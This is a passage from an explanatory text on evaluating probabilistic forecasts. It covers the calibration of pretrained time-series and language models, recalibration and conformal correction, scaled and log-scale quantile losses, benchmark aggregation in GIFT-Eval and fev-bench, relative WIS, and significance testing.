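| Calculated by horizon, then averaged | 9.7 points |
| Conditional on the forecast value, by horizon | 13.1 points |

The coverage error by horizon was 40% larger than the pooled error. Some increase is inevitable, because chance moves coverage up or down at each horizon and absolute errors don't cancel when averaged. But the increase was significantly larger than chance would produce for 82% of the testable combinations of model and dataset. The conditional error was larger still. Noise accounts for about half of that further increase, which was also significant for 65% of the combinations.

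The model Moirai-Small had a pooled coverage error of only 0.8 points on hourly traffic speeds in Seattle. But its coverage varied with the time of day, and errors of up to 38 points cancelled out over the 48-hour forecast. When the same model forecast high pollution in another dataset, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, instead of the expected 10%.

In the study's case studies, forecasts tended to be too extreme in both directions. Fosten and colleagues found a similar pattern in a standard model's forecasts of large losses on the S&P 500, which underestimated risk in calm periods and overestimated it in stressful ones. The miscalibration was worse at longer horizons and more extreme quantile levels.

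### Are pretrained forecasting models well calibrated?

Sundial, which simulates future paths, was the worst calibrated of the 14 models. Its nominal 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Increasing the number of simulated paths from 100 to 500 made almost no difference, so a shortage of paths doesn't explain the low coverage.

An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), was more positive. It compared five pretrained models with two baselines, the statistical model ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, on six datasets. The pretrained models were generally better calibrated, with pooled errors close to or below five percentage points. The exception was a series of monthly patent counts, on which every model was overconfident. The baselines' intervals were usually too wide.

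The two studies largely agree where they overlap. Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, which appear in both, had pooled errors of about five points in the larger study too. Its results look worse mainly because it included weaker models and used stricter measures. Adler and colleagues also found that the pretrained models' calibration errors grew at longer horizons, but on several datasets, including one of daily crime counts, the errors were still close to or below five points 64 steps ahead. But models that feed their own forecasts back in to reach distant horizons became overconfident.

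Training on the quantile loss may help calibration, but good calibration doesn't require it. Adler and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models avoid overconfidence because their developers trained them on this loss. Sundial and Chronos-T5, which had the largest pooled errors in the later study, were trained on other objectives. But so were the Moirai models, whose pooled errors of about five points were among the lowest. Adler and colleagues also fitted new output layers to existing models and found that two kinds of flexible distribution were about as well calibrated as quantiles.

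Meyer and colleagues tested their model t0-alpha on 97 forecasting tasks. Pooled over all forecast steps, its 80% interval covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% interval covered 47.8%. For every quantile from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of outcomes below it was within 1.4 percentage points of its level. But when each task counted equally, that share was 0.4 to 2.5 points too low at every level from 0.2 upwards. The share was lower on tasks with few forecast steps, which had little weight in the pooled results. The report doesn't split coverage by horizon or forecast value, so larger errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

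The tails were much worse because the model produces no quantiles outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and its software returns the nearest available one if a user asks for a more extreme level. As a result, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the supposed 0.01 quantile. Meyer and colleagues then extended the forecasts with exponential tails calculated from the outermost quantiles, which reduced that share to 1.6% and the quantile loss at that level from 0.110 to 0.064.

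On a smaller set of 12 tasks, Chronos-2 had the opposite weakness. Its 0.01 quantile covered 0.9% of outcomes, but its 80% interval covered only 74.4%. Good coverage in the middle of a distribution is therefore weak evidence of good coverage in the tails, and users should check the levels they rely on.

### Relabelling the levels

If a forecaster's 0.9 quantile has covered 80% of past outcomes, the simplest correction is to call it the 0.8 quantile. *Isotonic recalibration* applies this idea to all levels:

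1. Set aside past forecasts whose outcomes are known.
2. For each level, calculate the share of outcomes at or below the quantile.
3. Draw a curve through these shares that never falls as the level rises.
4. To obtain a quantile at a given level, find the original level whose coverage matched it and use that quantile.

Suppose the hospital's 0.95 quantile has covered 87% of outcomes and its 0.975 quantile has covered 92%. By interpolation, the original 0.965 quantile would have covered 90%, so the forecaster should report it as the new 0.9 quantile. In the study of 14 models, Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle covered 77% of later outcomes. After recalibration, the intervals ran from the original 0.021 to 0.975 quantiles and covered 91%.

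The researchers fitted this correction on the earliest 20% of forecasts in each series and tested it on the rest, using the 42 configurations with enough data. (If a series had only one forecast, they held out other series instead.) The pooled error fell by 37%, the per-horizon error by 19% and the conditional error by 15%. When they chose the forecasts for fitting at random, the pooled error fell by 67%. That figure is too optimistic for a forecaster who has only past data, because random selection mixes earlier and later periods.

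A single curve can't correct errors that differ between horizons, because it moves coverage at every horizon in the same direction. The hospital's 90% intervals had 96% coverage one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead. Using a higher original level could bring four-week coverage to 90%, but if admissions are normally distributed, it would also raise one-week coverage to almost 99%. The average error would fall only from 6 percentage points to 4.4.

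*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that no single relabelling can bring the error by horizon below half the initial difference between that error and the pooled error. For the hospital, this limit is three points. A forecaster with enough past data can avoid this limit by fitting a separate curve for each horizon. Errors that depend on the forecast value need a correction that also depends on that value.

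The correction also depends on which levels are used to fit it. When the researchers fitted the curve only on levels 0.1 to 0.9, it gave the 0.01 quantile the same new level as the 0.1 quantile. *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, extrapolated better and more than halved the coverage error in the tails.

### Moving the ends of the interval

*Split conformal prediction* leaves the levels alone and moves the ends of the interval by a fixed distance. Suppose the hospital's 80% interval ran from 80 to 130 in each of nine past weeks:

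| Admissions | 104 | 110 | 95 | 121 | 88 | 128 | 76 | 137 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance outside the interval | −24 | −20 | −15 | −9 | −8 | −2 | 4 | 7 | 20 |

The distance is negative when the outcome is inside the interval, and it then measures how far the outcome was from the nearer end. The forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate this distance for each of the n past cases and sort the results.
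2. Multiply the target coverage 1 − α by n + 1 and round up, which here gives 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. Take the distance at that position in the list as the offset. The eighth is 7.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by the offset, so 80 to 130 becomes 73 to 137.

The offset can be negative, in which case the interval shrinks.

The method works because, if the new week is like the old ones, its distance is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine old distances is therefore 8/10. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the original forecast, but it requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, which is rarely quite true of a time series.

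The offset is itself a quantile of the past distances, so it is a constant that minimises the total pinball loss over them, at level (1 − α)(n + 1)/n, which is 8/9 here. Any value from 7 to 20 gives the same minimum loss, and the method takes the smallest. The level is slightly above 0.8 to allow for the limited number of past cases. A 99% interval requires at least 99 past cases, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the sorted list of distances.

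Agrawal and O'Sullivan used a version with separate offsets for the two ends of the interval, recalculating these offsets each day from the previous 60 days of errors. This raised coverage of the neural network's 80% intervals from 77.8% of prices to 80.1%. Coverage of the 90% intervals rose from 89.5% to 90.0%, and the misses became more even, changing from 5.8% below and 4.7% above to 4.8% below and 5.2% above. Fixed offsets from the previous half-year made coverage of the 80% intervals too high, at 84.8%, so using recent errors worked better.

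However, the interval score for the 90% intervals worsened slightly, from £51.2 to £51.7, because the extra width added more to the score than avoiding misses removed. Coverage of prices above £200 rose only from 12% to 19%. The offset was the same for every hour of the day, so it couldn't widen the intervals more when a price spike was likely.

Combining the network with the quantile regression forest, which handled high prices better, was more effective. The combined intervals covered 65% of prices above £200 and had a score of £44.1, with almost exactly the same average width as the network's own intervals. A conformal offset can correct average coverage, but a forecaster needs better information to know when to issue a wide interval.

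### Correcting intervals from language models

A large coverage error leaves more room for improvement. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small language models on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, so an interval from 11 to 13 means from 100 billion to 10 trillion. The researchers had 500 questions for fitting corrections and another 500 for testing. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

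| Requested coverage | Actual coverage before correction | Interval score before | Interval score after conformal correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 27.92 | 20.78 | 26% |
| 95% | 59% | 55.58 | 42.68 | 23% |
| 99% | 64% | 237.57 | 108.98 | 54% |

Requesting higher coverage hardly changed how often the models' intervals contained the answer. But the interval score's penalty per unit of miss rises from 20 at 90% coverage to 200 at 99%, so the correction reduced the score most at 99%. The paper's abstract reports a 54% reduction, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini at 99%, while its text reports 59.4%, the average for three models. After correction, all three models had close to the requested coverage.

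These models are now old. The later ones in QuantSightBench covered up to 79% of answers with 90% intervals, though on different questions.

Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each possible answer. At the 90% level, this raised coverage from 63% to 85% but worsened the interval score from 27.92 to 33.32, because the intervals were too wide or their remaining misses were too large.

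## Comparing forecasters across many series

Pinball loss has the units of the outcome, so an average over many series depends mostly on the largest ones. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict weekly admissions at two hospitals for a year. An organiser averages the losses over weeks and quantile levels:

| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly admissions | 1,000 | 20 |
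| A's average pinball loss | 20 | 2 |
| B's average pinball loss | 22 | 1 |

B's loss is half of A's at the small hospital and only 10% higher at the large one. But A ranks first because its average loss over both hospitals is 11.0, compared with 11.5 for B. That ranking is right if a surplus or missing bed matters as much at one hospital as at the other. It is less useful for judging which method forecasts better in general, because the small hospital hardly affects the average.

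### Dividing by size or by a simple forecast's error

The *weighted quantile loss* (WQL) divides the total loss by the total of the absolute outcomes:

WQL = 2 × Σ L(q, y) / Σ |y|.

Pooled over the two hospitals, the WQL is 0.043 for A and 0.045 for B. A still wins because the organiser has divided both forecasters' totals by the same number. If the organiser instead calculates the WQL for each hospital and then averages, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.07, so the ranking reverses because the division comes before the averaging.

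The total of the outcomes measures their size, not how hard they are to forecast. If the average temperature is 10°C, a forecast has a WQL about 28 times lower in kelvins than in degrees Celsius, although the errors are identical.

The *scaled quantile loss* (SQL) divides each series' loss by the past error of a simple forecast. The usual choice is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same month last year. For series i with season length m, the divisor is

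aᵢ = average of |y(t) − y(t − m)| over the series' past,

and the SQL is the average over series of 2 × (average loss)/aᵢ. If a is 100 at the large hospital and 5 at the small one, A scores 0.40 and 0.80, for an average of 0.60. B scores 0.44 and 0.40, for an average of 0.42.

This divisor measures how much a series usually varies, but it can be close to zero. For a product that sells one unit about every hundred days, the average day-to-day change is about 0.02, so dividing by it multiplies each loss by 50. A few such products could dominate the average loss across series.

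A third option is to divide each forecaster's loss by a baseline forecaster's loss on the same outcomes. If the baseline's losses are 40 and 2.5, A's ratios are 0.50 and 0.80, and B's are 0.55 and 0.40. Analysts usually combine ratios with the geometric mean, which here is 0.63 for A and 0.47 for B.

The arithmetic mean of loss ratios can favour whichever forecaster serves as the baseline. If forecaster A's loss is twice B's on one series and half of B's on another, the mean ratio is 1.25 with either forecaster as the baseline, so the other looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

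### Which divisors keep the score honest

Dividing by a number that is fixed before the forecast, such as the past error in the SQL, only multiplies the loss by a constant, so the true quantile still minimizes the expected loss. If each loss is divided by its own outcome instead, the true quantile may no longer be the best forecast.

Suppose next week will bring 50 admissions with probability 80%, or 200 if an outbreak starts. The true quantile at level 0.9 is 200. With each loss divided by the outcome, the expected scores are:

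- 0.2 × 0.9 × 150/200 = 0.135 for a forecast of 50,
- 0.8 × 0.1 × 150/50 = 0.24 for a forecast of 200.

The forecaster scores better by ignoring the outbreak, because the division shrinks the penalty in the weeks when admissions are high, as it does in the percentage errors discussed earlier.

The WQL has a weak form of the same fault, because its divisor includes the outcomes being forecast. With thousands of unrelated outcomes, no single one changes the total much, so the incentive is negligible. It could matter in a small test, or if an epidemic moved all the outcomes together. Ratios to a baseline have a similar problem, since the baseline's loss also depends on the outcomes.

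### Scoring logarithms

Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring also reduces the influence of large series, and it keeps the score honest. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the quantile of log Y is the logarithm of the quantile of Y, just as the quantile of wind speed gave the quantile of wind power. A forecaster who reports the true quantile therefore gets the best expected score on either scale. In the outbreak example, the expected loss on logarithms is 0.25 for a forecast of 50 and 0.11 for a forecast of 200. (Means don't have this property, so an organiser can't do the same with squared error and forecasts of the mean.)

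Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue that the log scale suits epidemic forecasts because case numbers tend to grow or shrink by a percentage each week. Suppose 100 cases grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 a week, reaching 223 after four weeks. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.1 predicts 149, and one who assumes 0.3 predicts 332. Both misjudged the rate by 0.1, but their absolute errors are 73 and 109 cases. On the log scale, both errors are 0.4.

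Scoring on the log scale can also give large and small places equal weight. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, a perfect forecaster's expected CRPS is about 11 where the mean is 100 and about 1,100 where it is 10,000. On the log scale, it is about 0.11 in both places. If counts instead follow a Poisson distribution, their relative spread is larger in small places, so the log scale gives those places more weight. Bosse and colleagues show that taking square roots equalises the scores for Poisson counts.

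"Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales" applied log(x + 1) to forecasts and outcomes from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which changed the ranking of models. The log scale penalized missing the start of a wave more heavily and missing the fall after a peak less heavily. For example, a forecast of 10 followed by an outcome of 40 has an absolute error of 30, while a forecast of 1,000 followed by an outcome of 700 has an error of 300. On the log scale, the errors are about 1.3 and 0.4.

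The added 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, but the size of the constant affects the scores. For a median forecast of 5 and an outcome of 0, the absolute error is 1.8 with log(x + 1) but 6.2 with log(x + 0.01). Both versions are proper, but with the smaller constant, zeros can dominate the average.

Taking logarithms does not guarantee that every group of questions counts equally, either. Qin and Andriushchenko's test of language models used a logarithmic scale for scoring, but most models still had interval scores above 10 on questions with answers over 100,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's score reached 23.7. The models' errors on those questions were large even relative to the size of the answers.

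The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between two forecasts. Suppose the wind blows at 12 metres per second, and two median forecasts were 10 and 13.8. The higher forecast is closer in speed, with an error of 1.8 against 2. But if power grows with the cube of the speed, the lower forecast is closer in power, with an error of 728 units against 900. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows such a reversal for the CRPS and treats it as a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, because differences in that score between forecasts stay the same under any smooth change of scale. That argument is strongest when nobody can say which errors matter, but a wind farm operator who is paid for power has a good reason to score power.

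### How competitions and benchmarks combine the losses

Four widely used evaluations combine the losses in different ways:

| | Quantile levels | Divisor | How the results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEFCom2014 (energy) | 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99 | None | Average pinball loss |
| M5 (Walmart sales) | Nine, from 0.005 to 0.995 | Each series' average day-to-day change in the past | Average weighted by sales revenue |
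| GIFT-Eval | 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 | Total absolute outcomes in the dataset, then the seasonal naive score | Geometric mean over 97 tasks |
| fev-bench | 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 | Each series' past seasonal naive error, then the seasonal naive score | Geometric mean over 100 tasks |

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014) had separate tracks for electricity demand, prices, wind power and solar power, so it could average raw losses within a track without mixing, say, prices with demand.

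The series in the M5 competition ranged from products that sold a few units a month to the combined sales of all ten Walmart stores in the data. The scaled pinball loss put their errors on a common scale. Series with higher revenue then received more weight, because a retailer loses more from a bad forecast of a high-revenue product.

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench test general forecasting models, many of them pretrained. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) builds 97 tasks from 23 datasets by varying the frequency and the forecast horizon. For each task, it pools all series and time steps to compute the WQL at each of nine quantile levels, then averages the nine values. Series with large values therefore still dominate within a dataset. The benchmark then divides each task's score by the seasonal naive forecast's score and takes the geometric mean across tasks, which gives each task equal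 weight.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) chose the scaled quantile loss (SQL) for *fev-bench* so that large series would not dominate within a task either. They call the M5 score equivalent. The general form is the same, but M5 used different quantile levels, a one-day lag in the scaling and revenue weights. Their printed SQL formula sums the losses at the nine quantile levels without dividing by nine, so raw scores are nine times the average, but this factor cancels when they divide by the baseline's score.

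Publications often label the GIFT-Eval score "CRPS". *Zeus* (2026) and *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) say that the benchmark approximates the CRPS with a finite set of quantile levels, but a leaderboard column may show only the label. A "CRPS" of 0.5 on this benchmark means that the normalised loss is half that of the seasonal naive forecast, so it can't be compared with a CRPS measured in admissions or degrees. The nine levels also leave out the outer 10% of the distribution on each side, so the score doesn't penalise a model for badly wrong tails.

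Some entries in such tables don't measure the named model's own probabilistic forecasts. Chen and Wang point out that GIFT-Eval's protocol replaces a statistical model's results with those of the seasonal naive forecast if the model exceeds a time limit. It also treats some neural networks' point forecasts as a single sample, which makes all nine quantiles equal. A rival may beat such an entry just because its forecast has some spread. In fev-bench, a model receives the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt, on any task that its developers report overlapped with its training data. Moirai-2.0 received Chronos-Bolt's score on 28% of the tasks, and its overall result was close to Chronos-Bolt's.

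### Average improvement or number of wins

fev-bench reports two summaries. The skill score is the percentage by which a model's loss is lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, using the geometric mean over tasks. The win rate is the probability that the model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. Some of the results that Shchur and colleagues give for the SQL are:

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
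|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| Ensemble of statistical models | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% |

FlowState had a higher win rate than TabPFN-TS but a lower skill score. The statistical ensemble and CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, also ranked in a different order on the two measures. The win rate doesn't account for the size of a win, so a model can score well by winning narrowly on many tasks even if it does much worse than its competitors on a few. The win rate also changes when someone adds another model to the comparison. The skill score reflects the size of the differences, so a few tasks with very large ratios can affect it strongly. To limit this, fev-bench restricts each ratio to between 0.01 and 100.

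By October 2026, newer systems had beaten these scores. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TIMERSI*, reported a skill score of 49.0% for TimesFM 3.0. Their own system, in which a coding agent repeatedly revises the steps around TimesFM 3.0, scored 51.2%, higher than all 31 submissions they compared it with.

A system's rank on GIFT-Eval depends on the measure as well as the date. *TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, 2026) compares its own system, which chooses among models separately for each task, with all 129 complete public entries as downloaded on September 14, 2026. The system came third by average rank on scaled absolute error, which uses only the median, but eighth by average rank on the WQL. Thierry and Rochet conclude that its calibration lags behind its point accuracy. The WQL alone can't establish this, because the lower rank could instead come from quantiles that distinguish less well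 between easy and hard cases.

### When forecasters answered different questions

All these averages are fair comparisons only if every forecaster predicted the same targets. In the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, teams joined at different times and some covered only certain states. A team that skipped the weeks that were hardest to forecast would have a lower average WIS even if its forecasts were no better.

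Suppose a baseline and forecaster B cover ten quiet weeks and ten outbreak weeks, and forecaster A covers only the quiet ones:

| | Average WIS, quiet weeks | Average WIS, outbreak weeks | Average over weeks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| A | 8 | – | 8 |
| B | 9 | 30 | 19.5 |

A's average is less than half of B's, mostly because A had easier weeks. *Relative WIS* compares each pair of forecasters only on the forecasts they share. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, calculate it as follows:

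1. For each pair, divide one forecaster's average WIS by the other's over the forecasts that both made.
2. For each forecaster, take the geometric mean of these ratios, including the ratio of 1 with itself.
3. Divide by the baseline's geometric mean, so that the baseline scores 1.

A's ratios are 8/10 against the baseline and 8/9 against B, so its geometric mean is (1 × 0.8 × 0.889)^(1/3) = 0.893. B's ratios are 19.5/30 and 9/8, which give 0.901. The baseline's are 10/8 and 30/19.5, which give 1.244. Dividing by the baseline's mean gives a relative WIS of 0.718 for A and 0.724 for B, which is almost a tie.

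If nobody skips a forecast, relative WIS is a forecaster's average WIS divided by the baseline's. If there are gaps, using it means assuming that a forecaster's relative performance on the shared forecasts would have carried over to the missing ones. The table doesn't show how A would have done in an outbreak. Relative WIS also doesn't correct for size, because each ratio compares two averages that large states dominate. An organiser who wants small states to count can take logarithms before scoring.

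Rankings may also change over time. Ray and colleagues found that some teams moved between the best and the worst within a few weeks. They concluded that an equally weighted median of all teams' quantiles was a good choice for the Hub's combined forecast unless some teams had a stable record of doing well.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

The Diebold–Mariano test asks whether one forecaster's lower average loss could be due to luck. The analyst calculates the difference d between the two forecasters' losses for each target, then divides the average difference by its standard error:

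DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + ...).

Here n is the number of targets, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j steps apart. In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Some weeks are hard for everyone to forecast, and taking the difference between two forecasters' losses each week removes much of this shared variation. Suppose each forecaster's weekly loss has a standard deviation of 20, but the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of only 4. With 50 independent weeks, the standard error of the average difference is 0.57. An analyst who treated the two sets of losses as independent samples would get a standard error of 4.0 and could miss a real difference.

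The covariances matter when targets overlap. In *Reading the Room with AI* (November 2026), Ortiz and Rodrigo forecast average US economic growth over the next four quarters. They made a new forecast every quarter, so neighbouring targets share three of their four quarters, and one unexpected recession quarter affects four targets. They estimate that the 70 targets are equivalent to about 20 independent observations.

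A simple calculation gives a similar number. If each quarter contributes independently to the differences, the correlations are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for targets one, two and three quarters apart. The variance of the average is then 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times as large as for independent targets, so 70 targets are as informative as 17.5 independent ones. Ignoring the overlap would give a standard error half the correct size.

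To test whether minutes of Federal Reserve meetings help to predict growth, one study added an index of disagreement, which a language model had extracted from the minutes, to a forecasting model with 123 economic series. The pinball loss over 19 quantile levels fell by 4.1%. The average difference in loss was −0.0253 (standard error 0.0098). After a correction for small samples, the test statistic was −2.47, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

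Their estimate of V gives less weight to covariances between more distant targets. In the simple calculation above, it would give a factor of 2.75 instead of 4, making the standard error 17% too small. Correcting this would weaken the statistic to about −2.0, which is still significant in a one-sided test. The result is more credible because they chose this comparison before generating any forecasts. They tried many other measures, and some would have looked useful by chance.

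Loss differences can also be dependent across series. If a heatwave raises electricity demand in 500 towns, the 500 loss differences that day are far from independent. To account for this, an analyst can average the differences over towns for each day and apply the test to the daily averages.

Benchmarks need to compare models across tasks instead of days. Shchur and colleagues drew random samples of 100 tasks from fev-bench, with replacement, and recalculated the comparison for each pair of models. Chronos-2's lead over the other models was significant, but the order of TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could easily have been reversed if different tasks had been selected. Shchur and colleagues also avoided using the same dataset at several horizons, because the results would be correlated. GIFT-Eval does reuse datasets in this way, so its 97 tasks provide less evidence than 97 unrelated ones would.

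### When another score changes the ranking

Pinball loss is one of a family of quantile scores, and a significant difference in pinball loss applies only to that score. If two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated and one uses all of the other's information plus some more, the better-informed one has the better expected score under every member of the family. Real forecasters are rarely perfectly calibrated, so their ranking can depend on which score is used.

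Suppose two forecasters give the 0.9 quantile of admissions for a quiet week and a busy week:

| | Quiet week | Busy week | Total pinball loss | Total loss on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 20 | 200 | | |
| Forecaster A | 25 | 194 | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Forecaster B | 60 | 210 | 5.0 | 0.11 |

B has the lower pinball loss because A's forecast for the busy week was six beds too low, but A has the lower loss when it is computed on logarithms because B's forecast for the quiet week was three times too high.

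A *Murphy diagram* shows where such disagreements come from. It uses the simple one-threshold scores from which every member of the family is built, described earlier with hospital beds. For each threshold, the analyst plots each forecaster's average score. In the example, the totals for each bed are:

| Beds | A's loss per bed | B's loss per bed |
|---|---|---|
| 21–25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 26–60 | 0 | 0.1 |
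| 195–200 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 201–210 | 0 | 0.1 |

Summing over the beds with equal weights gives the pinball losses, 5.9 and 5.0. A score that gives more weight to the low-numbered beds, as the logarithm does, favours A.

If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every score in the family. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* shows that checking a finite number of thresholds is enough, because the curves change only at forecast or observed values. If the curves cross, as here, the analyst has to decide which thresholds matter. A manager deciding only whether to open a ward for bed 121 onwards can compare the curves at that threshold.

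The paper also plots the difference between two curves with 95% confidence bands. The bands apply to one threshold at a time, so across many thresholds they may exclude zero at a few by chance.

### Does a lower loss lead to better decisions?

If a newsvendor's costs are proportional to the shortage or surplus, a lower pinball loss at the quantile level that matches those costs is by definition a lower cost. Averaging the loss over many levels mixes many cost ratios, and other decisions have costs of a different form, so a lower average loss does not necessarily mean a lower cost.

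*Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) tests the connection with simulated trading on the German electricity market. A company with a battery buys power in the hour with the lowest forecast price and sells in the hour with the highest. It bids at an upper quantile of the price when buying and offers at a lower quantile when selling, so that most orders go through. The battery loses 10% of the energy when charging and another 10% when discharging, so buying at €40 and selling at €100 earns 0.9 × 100 − 40/0.9 = €45.6.

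Each day, the company used whichever of nine forecasting models had done best over the previous 30 days. Serafin and Uniejewski compared several definitions of "best". For almost every choice of quantiles, profit per megawatt-hour was highest when the company chose models by their coverage in the two trading hours, meaning how often the price was below the bid in the buying hour and above the offer in the selling hour. Among the criteria based on pinball loss, the average over all hours and 99 quantile levels did best, even though most of those forecasts were not used in the trades.

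The trading rules probably explain why the coverage criterion performed best. An accepted order is executed at the market price, so the distance between that price and the bid has no effect on profit. The bid affects profit only by determining whether the order is accepted, which is what the coverage criterion measures. The result therefore supports matching the score to the decision more than it supports using coverage in general. It also comes from one market and one strategy, and profit per megawatt-hour doesn't show which criterion produced the most total profit.

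A model's overall leaderboard position may also be a poor guide to how well it forecasts series with a particular feature. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took series from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench and strengthened certain features, such as a trend or a changing seasonal pattern. They then measured how well each model forecast the altered series and whether its forecasts changed as they should. On real data with a given feature, models chosen using these measurements did better than those chosen from the overall leaderboard. The measurements use point forecasts and forecast error, so the study doesn't show whether the same holds for quantiles or for profits. A user with enough past data can compare the candidate models directly by using each one's forecasts to make the actual decision on that data and adding up the costs.
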